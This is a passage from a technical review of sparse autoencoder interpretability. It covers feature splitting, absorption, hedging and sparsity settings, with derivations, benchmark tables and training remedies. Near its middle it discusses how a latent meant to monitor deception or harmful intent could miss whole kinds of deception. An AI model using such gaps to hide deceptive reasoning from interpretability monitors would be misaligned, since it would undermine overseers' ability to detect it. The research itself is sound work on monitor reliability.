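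Leask and colleagues looked for composition in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, or meta-SAE, to reconstruct the decoder columns of the first from a few "meta-latents". The first SAE had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304, of which about four were active for each column. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports, words that start with "R" and references to Ireland, among others. A language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents identified that latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

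The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is fairly good evidence that large dictionaries partly recombine the contents of smaller ones. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, so these decompositions miss nearly half of what distinguishes the latents.

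*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, raises two further objections. The meta-SAE uses only decoder weights and doesn't test when the latents fire or how they affect the output. Stitching imposes a cut-off on cosine similarities that vary continuously. The second objection affects the count of 657, because if a latent splits into sufficiently different parts, they can all fall below the 0.7 cut-off, and stitching would then count each one as novel.

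### Why training favours narrower latents

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that the training objective would split a broad concept even if the network had a feature for it, so a split does not show that the network lacks one. Dorrell derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty. One of them rules out a pair of latents in which the first fires only when the second does, unless both point in the same direction.

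Suppose the network has a feature for dogs and another for labradors, stored along perpendicular directions. All labradors are dogs, so a dictionary with one latent for each feature would need both to fire at strength 1 on a labrador, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent along the sum of the two directions would reduce this to 1.41. Training can avoid the overlap by dropping the general latent and learning one for each breed, since those latents never fire together. It can also keep the general latent but stop it from firing on labradors, which is feature absorption.

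Dorrell checked a published GPT-2 dictionary for pairs of latents that break the condition. On text like the training data, he found none among the roughly 14 million ordered pairs formed by 3,700 active latents. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so not every collection of latents would meet the condition. The theory covers dictionaries with an L1 penalty and ideal encoders. For those dictionaries, a missing "dog" latent is weak evidence that the network lacks a "dog" feature.

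The objective also provides no natural stopping point. Whenever two latents fire on an input, one latent aligned with that input could reconstruct it with a smaller penalty. Dorrell shows that, given enough latents, there is an optimal dictionary with one latent for every data point. Real dictionaries are far smaller than that, though, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that sufficiently large dictionaries recover the lost general latents.

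*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives an example of splitting in data with no finer structure to find. The data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so the natural dictionary has two latents. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents has a lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty weight tested up to about 7. The same paper describes a split in GPT-2 small that seems similarly arbitrary. When the model predicts which of two names should complete a sentence, it tracks a position with two possible values. This information is spread over at least ten latents, which fire on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious meaning.

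The number of latents a dictionary has for a direction can also depend on how much activations vary along it rather than how much the network uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that one ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction, although changing the activation along that direction barely affected the output after the first token. An SAE whose objective also rewarded preserving the network's output had only two latents there.

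### What a split does to the cosine

Suppose a concept's direction is the sum of $n$ unit vectors $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the decoder columns of the latents that share the concept, and every pair of them has cosine $r$. A difference of means gives this direction (up to its length) if each latent fires on an equal share of the concept's examples, at the same strength, and nothing else differs between the positive and negative examples. Write $v = \sum_i d_i$. Then

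$$v \cdot d_i = 1 + (n-1)r, \qquad \lVert v \rVert^2 = n\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr),$$

and dividing the first by $\lVert v \rVert$ gives

$$\cos(v, d_i) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}}.$$

| Cosine between the latents ($r$) | 2 latents | 4 latents | 16 latents | Limit for many latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

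With perpendicular latents, a probe for a real concept barely passes a threshold of 0.7 after a two-way split (cosine 0.71) and fails after a three-way split (0.58). As the number of latents grows, the cosine approaches $\sqrt{r}$, so a probe can pass however finely the concept splits if $r$ is at least 0.49. Such a value is plausible when the latents are variants of one thing. If each decoder column is an equal mix of a shared "dog" direction and a perpendicular direction for the breed, then $r = 0.5$. Averaging over many breeds cancels most of the breed-specific parts, leaving a probe that points along "dog" and has a cosine of about 0.71 with every breed's latent.

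In practice, latents rarely split a concept evenly. If two perpendicular latents cover 90% and 10% of a concept's examples, a difference-of-means probe has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first and 0.11 with the second. The probe appears to match a single latent almost perfectly, even though that latent misses a tenth of the examples.

A split can also leave the cosine unchanged. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* analyses an idealised case in which the narrower latents keep the original decoder direction and divide the inputs among themselves. Each narrower latent still has a cosine of 1 with the original, but its co-activation with the original falls to the square root of its share of the energy. With four equal parts, each co-activation is 0.5.

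It is therefore hard to predict which dictionary width suits a given probe. Leask and colleagues used the best single latent from each of their GPT-2 dictionaries as a classifier on eight labelled datasets and found no consistent relationship between width and accuracy. Splitting lowers $P(M \mid F)$, as comparing the wrong pair of directions does, so a mismatch is weaker evidence against the probe.

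### Features with more than one dimension

Some features seem to need more than one direction, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove that a standard SAE must split such a feature if too few latents can fire for it at once.

Suppose the feature fills part of a $d$-dimensional subspace, its contribution to the activation has length $t$, and at most $k$ latents may fire for it, with $k < d$. To reconstruct every value to within an error $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

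$$N \geq C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one latent firing at a time, the exponent is 1. Since activations cannot be negative, each latent covers only an arc around its own direction, and reaching every point to within 5% of the radius takes 63 latents. Halving the error takes 126. For a four-dimensional feature with one latent firing, the exponent is 3, so halving the error multiplies the bound by eight.

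This requirement disappears once $k$ reaches $d$. If two latents may fire together, four latents pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes can reconstruct the whole circle exactly. But an L1 penalty still favours extra latents. A point halfway between two axes requires a total activation of $1.41t$ from the latents along the axes, but only $t$ from a latent that points at it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the expected loss if the penalty is weak enough ($\lambda < t/\sqrt{d}$). The proof assumes that the feature takes all directions in its subspace equally often and that the encoder chooses the best activations.

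The L1 proof does not cover TopK dictionaries, but an experiment with artificial data suggests that they split features when the limit on active latents (L0) is tight. Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents that accounted for 90% of a feature's reconstruction. When they lowered L0 from 64 to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features rose from about 32 to 647, and reconstruction got worse. For four-dimensional features, the count stayed near 8.

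Splits of this kind occur in language models too. In a published dictionary for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The twelve most important supplied only 28% of the total activation on those names. The redundancy looks milder elsewhere. When Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar decoder columns in the same dictionary, the typical group had 1.67 times as many latents as the number of dimensions needed to capture 80% of its variance. The ratio for a GPT-2 dictionary was 2.18.

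When a larger dictionary splits a circular feature into more latents, a probe can match one of them more easily. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents covering a circle, each latent firing on its own arc. If the latents are evenly spaced, every direction in the circle's plane has a cosine of at least $\cos(\pi/N)$ with the nearest of $N$ latents, which is 0.71 for 4 latents, 0.92 for 8 and 0.99 for 24. A probe for "March" would match a latent in the largest dictionary, but so would a probe pointing to an arbitrary spot between March and April. The match shows that the probe direction lies in a plane the network uses, but gives little evidence about whether the concept is a feature in its own right.

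Dalili and Mahdavi propose a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), which replaces single latents with groups that each have several decoder directions. The encoder keeps the groups with the largest overall activation, so several coordinates within a group can be active without any penalty for using more than one. Another term in the loss shrinks dimensions that a group does not need. They prove that, for a single feature under the same idealised conditions and with large enough groups, the best solution uses one group that spans exactly the feature's subspace.

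In Mistral-7B, one SASA group arranged the months in a ring, in calendar order. In prompts that called for a month name, removing the part of the activation in a months group's subspace reduced the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the units that detect a family of concepts, such as weekdays, can also be used to identify which member is present. A classifier using one six-dimensional group was right 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best standard design with up to six latents. SASA's reconstructions preserved slightly less of the model's performance (98.7% against 99.6–99.7%). Short descriptions also predicted the activity of SASA groups less well than that of ordinary latents.

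To compare a probe with a group of latents, a researcher would measure how much of the probe direction's length lies inside the group's subspace. This avoids the false mismatches that splitting causes, but it is less specific, because every direction within the months subspace would get a perfect score, whether it represented March, summer or nothing that people have a name for.

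## Feature absorption: latents that stay silent where their concept is present

In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent writes the concept's direction there. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, describe a latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, in which narrower latents replace the general one. In absorption the general latent survives and still points in the concept's direction, so a probe can match it almost perfectly even though the latent doesn't fire on some of the concept's examples.

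Researchers also use "absorption" more loosely. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three notions of absorption, including one in which a general latent replaces the specific ones.

### How the training loss rewards absorption

Suppose a network stores a parent feature, "starts with S", along a unit vector $f_1$ and a child feature, "the word short", along a perpendicular unit vector $f_2$. The child never occurs without the parent. When both are present at strength 1, the activation is $f_1 + f_2$. Replacing two separate latents with one along the sum lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, and the number of active latents from 2 to 1. But the parent also occurs without the child, so the dictionary still needs a parent latent for those inputs. The penalty is lowest when that latent stays silent whenever the child is present.

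Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily all the way from separate latents to this arrangement. They describe the degree of absorption with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

If only the parent is present, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent at 0. If both are present, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

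$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent is present alone. The expected L1 penalty is then

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

which decreases as $\delta$ grows.

The proof slightly overstates how much absorption reduces the penalty, because it lets the child's decoder column grow longer than 1. If every column must have length 1, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the penalty when both features are present is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still decreases throughout as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, but it falls from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1.

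In a TopK dictionary, absorption frees one of the $k$ active latents to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in an artificial example with a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs.

### A toy model with known features

Chanin and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial activations with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present in 25% of activations and each of the others in 5%, always at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

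They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also present, still on 5% of inputs. The SAE still learned features 2 and 3 perfectly. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two features' directions.

| | Cosine with parent | Cosine with child | Fires on parent's examples | Fires on child's examples |
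|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | 1 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Merged latent | 0.71 | 0.71 | 20% | 100% |

The parent feature is present on 25% of inputs, but the parent latent fires on only 20%, so its recall is 80%. The latent's decoder cosine with the parent feature is still 1. The merged latent passes a cosine threshold of 0.7 for both features, although it fires on only a fifth of the parent feature's examples.

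Comparing activations as well as directions would help only if the threshold were strict. As in a split that leaves the decoder direction unchanged, co-activation falls only to the square root of the share of the concept's examples that the latent still covers. Co-activation is 0.89 here, and would still be 0.71 if the latent missed half of the examples. Absorption shows more clearly in the encoder. With full absorption, the parent's encoder row is $f_1 - f_2$, whose cosine with $f_1$ is 0.71, and absorbing three perpendicular children would lower this to 0.5. However, the encoder cosine depends on how many children are absorbed, not on how common they are.

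The toy model also shows a problem with treating the dictionary as independent evidence. Suppose a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe for the child, using all inputs without the child as negatives. Every positive example contains the parent, but only 21% of the negatives do, so the probe points along $0.79f_1 + f_2$. Its cosine is 0.99 with the merged latent but only 0.78 with the child's true direction. A probe trained with negatives only from inputs that contain the parent would recover $f_2$ exactly, but its cosine with the merged latent would be only 0.71. The less accurate probe matches the latent better because both mix the parent's direction into the child's. Training the dictionary without labels does not prevent this, since the two features also occur together in its training data.

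### Partial absorption

A merged latent reconstructs the parent and child features in a fixed ratio, which works only if their relative strengths stay the same. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary slightly, the parent latent started to fire weakly, making up the difference. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22. When the parent's strength was 0.9, its latent fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it didn't fire.

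These numbers are consistent if the child latent's decoder column has length 1, because firing at 1.27 then supplies all of the child feature and about 0.78 of the parent feature, which leaves 0.22 for the parent latent. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

Absorption also happens when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. In a version where the parent accompanied the child 95% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. The latent still covers these examples if any activation above zero counts, but a researcher who sets a higher cut-off to filter out weak activations may count them as misses.

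### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe for each first letter in Gemma 2 2B. Then, in each of many published dictionaries for the model, they found the latent whose encoder row was most similar to each probe. One latent, or at most a couple, usually stood out clearly, which would confirm the probes by the matching argument. But in every dictionary, these latents recognised first letters less well than the probes did.

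The main example comes from a dictionary for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 seems to stand for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short", which the probe classifies correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead. Its decoder column has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the probe direction on "short" as latent 6510 adds on other words.

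Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They gave it prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a word whose letter was missing. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Removing latent 1085 on "short" lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they took the probe direction out of latent 1085's contribution, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. That component has a cosine of only 0.12 with the latent's column, so taking it out leaves 99% of the column's length, but it produced almost all of the latent's effect on spelling.

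This example also gives a reason to choose cosine thresholds carefully. If 0.12 is about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine with the probe, then that cosine is only about 0.6, and latent 6510 would fail a threshold of 0.7. Comparing the probe's weights, which are a reading direction, with a decoder column, which is a writing direction, probably lowers the cosine.

Absorption may also explain some failed attempts to edit the model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that the model gives for a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce such uneven results, because switching off a latent that is already silent changes nothing.

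### Measuring the absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" example into a metric. For each letter, they use k-sparse probing to find the main latents, including any that split the letter between them. They then collect the words on which all of these latents are silent but the logistic-regression probe is correct, and estimate how much removing each active latent would affect the model's spelling. They count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions: its cosine with the probe is above 0.025, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is

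$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words with that letter that the probe gets right}}.$$

They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and expect similar results from any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any lead between 0.5 and 3.0. The cosine condition is very weak. In a space with about 2,300 dimensions, like Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, more than a tenth of random directions would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, so the metric depends mostly on the effect of removing the latent.

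Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK and L1 dictionaries they trained for two other models. The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

The metric probably undercounts absorption. It misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction, because it requires one latent to have a much larger effect than the rest. It also misses partial absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely silent. It works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, though absorption may well continue in later layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will give its answer, so removing a latent at the word's position has little effect after that.

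Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, adapted the metric to cover all layers, partial absorption and groups of absorbing latents. The main change, which Chanin and colleagues also discuss, is to replace the removal experiment with a calculation. If $w$ is the probe direction, latent $l$ supplies the share

$$\frac{f_l(x)\, d_l \cdot w}{x \cdot w}$$

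of the activation's projection onto it. When Dalili and Mahdavi apply the benchmark, they count full absorption if the main latents are silent and another latent supplies at least 40% of the projection. They also extend the test from first letters to families of concepts.

### The circularity problem

Both versions of the metric rely on the probe. They count a latent's silence as an error only where the probe succeeds, and the benchmark then looks for other latents that project onto the probe direction (*Feature Hedging*, 2025). *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the probes as a "ground truth" for which directions encode first letters. This is a reasonable way to evaluate a dictionary, but the matching argument uses the dictionary to evaluate the probe, so combining the two can be circular.

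Suppose a probe for harmful intent fires on some requests where the matching latent is silent. The probe may be wrong, or a more specific latent may have absorbed harmful intent. If the only evidence for absorption is that the probe fires and some active latent has a slightly positive cosine with it, the researcher has assumed that the probe is right, which the dictionary was supposed to test. In a dictionary with an L0 of 59, about seven of the latents active on a typical input would pass the 0.025 cosine threshold even if their directions were random. If a researcher can always explain a mismatch as absorption, mismatches give no evidence about whether the concept is a feature.

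The spelling experiments avoid the circularity with two kinds of outside evidence. The first is the spelling itself. "Short" starts with S regardless of what any probe or latent does, so latent 6510 misses an example of the concept. But this doesn't prove that it misses an example of the network's feature. The network might store the spelling of common words separately and have no general "starts with S" feature active on "short". Then the latent's silence would be correct.

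The removal experiment addresses that possibility. Chanin and colleagues trained the probe on one set of words and tested on another. For "short", the model's answer depended on the component of latent 1085 along the probe direction. This is good evidence that the model uses the same direction for "short" as for other S words. But the evidence comes from intervening on the model, which a researcher could do without a dictionary by removing the probe direction from the activation itself. The benchmark's version of the metric still has the spelling labels but lacks this causal evidence.

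Both kinds of evidence are much harder to get for a concept such as deception. No simple rule determines whether a statement is deceptive, since that depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to do. If researchers label statements by the situation in which the model produced them, a disagreement between probe and latent could also come from a labelling error. There is also no obvious single output, like the score for the letter S, that shows whether the model has used the feature.

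For a concept like deception, it is also unclear which latents might absorb examples. Most of the absorbing latents in the spelling experiments respond to a particular word, so they are easy to recognise. A deception latent could stay silent on examples where a latent for flattery, invented citations or something nobody has thought to look for fires instead. It could catch most examples in a test set and still miss an entire kind of deception. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where people need to know that a latent covers the whole concept.

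### Training methods that reduce absorption

Since absorption lowers the training loss, more training is unlikely to remove it. The main remedies change the loss instead.

Bussmann and colleagues train Matryoshka SAEs. Their dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents, and the first 2,048 must also reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five reconstructions. This discourages absorption. Suppose the first 2,048 latents include the parent latent but not the child's. On an input with both features, the squared error of their reconstruction is 2 if the parent latent stays silent and 1 if it fires. The child's latent, which comes later in the dictionary, then only has to supply what the parent latent leaves out.

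With an L0 of 40, the dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. A letter needed one latent on average instead of three. But the dictionary explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

Bussmann and colleagues also followed one concept through dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a general one that still fired on both.

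Another remedy is to penalise similar decoder columns, because absorption makes them more alike. In the toy model, the parent's column is perpendicular to the child's when they are separate, but has a cosine of 0.71 with the merged column. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, divide the latents into random groups, find each latent's most similar neighbour in its group and penalise the square of the cosine. With an L0 of 70, this reduced absorption by 65% compared with ordinary SAEs and added little to the training time. They object that Matryoshka SAEs suffer from feature hedging, in which a dictionary that is too narrow mixes correlated features into the same latent. The small inner dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs are prone to this.

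Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty that depends on how a pair of latents behaves over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent, they find the one with the most similar decoder column and compute

$$\cos^2(d_i, d_j)\,\bigl(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\bigr),$$

where $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations over the batch and a negative cosine counts as zero. Take a batch of 100 inputs from the toy model, with the parent alone on 20 and both features on 5. The total L1 penalty is 30 for separate latents and 27.1 after full absorption, so L1 favours absorption. The sum of the two norms is $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$ after absorption, so it favours keeping them separate.

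Minimizing the sum alone would still leave some absorption. In this example, the sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the child's latent has absorbed a third of the parent's strength. The cosine factor removes that remaining incentive, because the penalty is zero when the two columns are perpendicular.

Jin and colleagues compared these methods in dictionaries with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs, and the others come from single runs.

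| Absorption rate | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | Qwen3 8B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

In the paper's own results, Matryoshka SAEs did better on absorption than C2R on both Gemma and Llama, although the paper describes C2R as the best method for absorption in those runs. The case for C2R is stronger if reconstruction also matters. On Gemma, C2R scored 0.963 and Matryoshka 0.960 on a measure of how well the reconstruction preserves the model's output, where 1 is perfect. The difference between C2R and OrtSAE on Gemma is within the uncertainty of the five runs.

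Doubling the training data to a billion tokens didn't reduce the absorption rate of the BatchTopK SAE for Gemma, which was 0.215 afterward. The model and layer can matter more than the training method. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE for Qwen had less absorption than any of the special designs for Gemma.

Newer designs have not clearly improved on Matryoshka SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that its dictionaries, which learn a hierarchy of latents, perform about as well on absorption. It also reports more absorption in SAEs based on matching pursuit, which activate latents one at a time, than in TopK SAEs.

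If the network stores two features in similar directions, a penalty on similar columns could also push their latents apart, making both a worse match for a correct probe. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

It is also uncertain how well the benchmark scores measure a dictionary's overall quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found serious faults in two other SAEBench scores, which Bussmann and colleagues had used as evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. One fault was that the scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer. Chanin did not audit the absorption score, because it measures one specific failure rather than general quality. The absorption rates in the table are for first letters, where the correct answers are known, so they don't measure how often a latent for harmful intent would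 fail to activate when that intent is present, even in a Matryoshka SAE.

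## How the sparsity setting changes what a latent means

The matching argument's third premise is that a latent that matches a probe would also appear in a dictionary with a different width, sparsity or seed. L0 affects which examples a latent fires on, and sometimes which feature it stands for, though researchers have mostly treated it as a way to trade sparsity against reconstruction accuracy.

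### Precision and recall

The first-letter experiments show the effect in a real model. Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a published collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2 with a wide range of L0 settings. In low-L0 dictionaries, the latent most similar to a first-letter probe had high precision and low recall, so it rarely fired on words that didn't start with the letter but missed many that did. In high-L0 dictionaries, it fired on most words that started with the letter but also on many that didn't.

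Absorption explains part of the low recall, since it was more common in sparser and wider dictionaries. Letters also split among several latents more often when L0 was low. Precision is probably low at high L0 because latents fire on weaker evidence when more of them can be active.

The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against calling this the optimal L0, because the best value depends on the letter. The lowest L0 worked best for "z", which few words start with, while around 30–50 worked best for other letters. When they edited the model's spelling by switching latents on and off, an L0 of 75–150 worked best.

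The same trade-off appears in artificial data where every feature is a direction by construction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, about 34 of them active at a time, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. Raising L0 from 15 to 45 increased recall and reduced precision. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for logistic-regression probes. So when a probe and its matching latent disagree about an example, the latent may well be wrong. However, the probes were trained on labels for the exact features that generated the data, and nobody has such labels for a language model.

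### Feature hedging

The SAEs in that experiment had one latent for every four features. A dictionary this narrow tends to mix correlated features, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging. Their simplest example in *Feature Hedging* has two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single latent. The parent feature $f_1$ is present on 25% of inputs. The child feature $f_2$ is present on 20% of those inputs and never occurs without $f_1$.

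Suppose the latent reads and writes along one direction, $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. If $\theta = 0$, it represents the parent perfectly and ignores the child. Tilting it towards the child has two effects on the squared error:

- On the 20% of inputs with only the parent, the error rises from 0 to $\sin^2\theta$.
- On the 5% of inputs with both features, the error falls from 1 to $1 - \sin 2\theta$.

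The expected error is therefore

$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

For a small tilt, the added error on the first group grows with $\theta^2$, but the reduction on the second grows with $\theta$, so some tilt always lowers the total error. The error is lowest at about 13°, where it falls from 0.05 to 0.038. At that angle, the latent contains the child at 0.24 times the parent's strength. The SAE that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained on this data had a ratio of about a quarter.

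A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the tilted latent still fires only when the parent is present. A stronger penalty can help when the two features are merely correlated, because a tilted latent would then also fire on some inputs with $f_2$ alone.

Negatively correlated features also mix, but with the opposite sign. The decoder's bias adds an average amount of $f_2$ to every reconstruction. When $f_1$ is present, $f_2$ is rarer than usual, so that amount is too large, and the latent for $f_1$ can reduce the error by subtracting some of $f_2$.

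Hedging is caused by reconstruction error, not by the pressure for sparsity that causes absorption. It changes the encoder and decoder alike, whereas absorption makes them differ. Adding a second latent to the one-latent SAE replaces hedging with absorption, so a researcher who narrows a dictionary to avoid absorption gets more hedging.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been representing part of a new latent's feature, the old latent's decoder column should shift along the new latent's direction. The shift was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was greater than chance even with 65,536. In one case, a new latent for style sheets took over part of an older latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use when linking to style sheets.

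Mild hedging barely lowers a latent's cosine with its main feature. In the two-feature example, the latent's cosine with the parent is 0.97. A difference-of-means probe for the parent also picks up some of the child and points along $f_1 + 0.2f_2$, so its cosine with the latent is above 0.999, higher than the cosine of either with the parent. Hedging over many features lowers the cosine more. If a latent picked up sixteen perpendicular features, each at a quarter of the main feature's strength, its cosine with the main feature would drop to 0.71.

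### When L0 is too low or too high

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this with five artificial features, two of them active on average. An SAE with an average of two active latents (an L0 of 2) recovered all five. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. One feature was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each mixed in some of it, with the same sign as the correlation.

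They also work through an example with two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. Suppose 40% of inputs contain only $f_1$, 40% contain both features at strength 1, and the rest contain neither. With a latent for each feature, the SAE loses one feature whenever both are present, for an expected squared error of 0.4. Replacing the first latent with a 3:2 mix of $f_1$ and $f_2$ lowers this to 0.154. Full absorption, with one latent for $f_1$ and another for $f_1 + f_2$, would lower it to zero, so it is the best option here on reconstruction alone.

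Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. As in hedging, a small tilt reduces the error in proportion to its size and increases it in proportion to its square. The proof doesn't explain the signs of the mixing. It predicts positive mixing even between uncorrelated features, which did not mix in the experiments, probably because the trained SAEs have a bias and the SAE in the proof does not.

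With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent, while one with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents. Choosing by reconstruction error would favor the SAE with an L0 of 5, which had a squared error of 2.73, over the correct dictionary, which had an error of 4.88 when restricted to the same L0.

Reconstruction accuracy can be just as misleading when L0 is too high. In Bal's toy network, SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered 77% of the represented features at an L0 of about 4 but only 15% at an L0 of about 15, although the SAEs with the higher L0 reconstructed the activations more accurately.

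### When specific latents merge into a general one

Sparsity can also determine whether a dictionary has separate latents for related concepts. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the penalty at which a single general latent starts to give a lower loss than several specific ones. For example, latents for apple, banana and pear collapse into one for fruit. They call this absorption, although the term usually means the reverse.

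Their model has a shared parent direction $v$ and a perpendicular residual $r_i$ for each child, so that child $i$ lies along $v + \alpha r_i$. The residual scale $\alpha$ says how much the children differ. If $k$ children are active together, the activation is

$$x = kv + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of active children. Each active latent incurs a penalty $\lambda$. A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs $x$ exactly at a total cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent latent loses all the residuals, for a cost of $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The parent latent is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

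$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, this critical penalty is 0.5 with two active children and about 0.28 with ten. At a penalty of 0.4, the dictionary would keep specific latents for a family whose children usually appear in pairs, but not for one whose children appear ten at a time. If only one child is ever active, the dictionary would keep the specific latents at any penalty.

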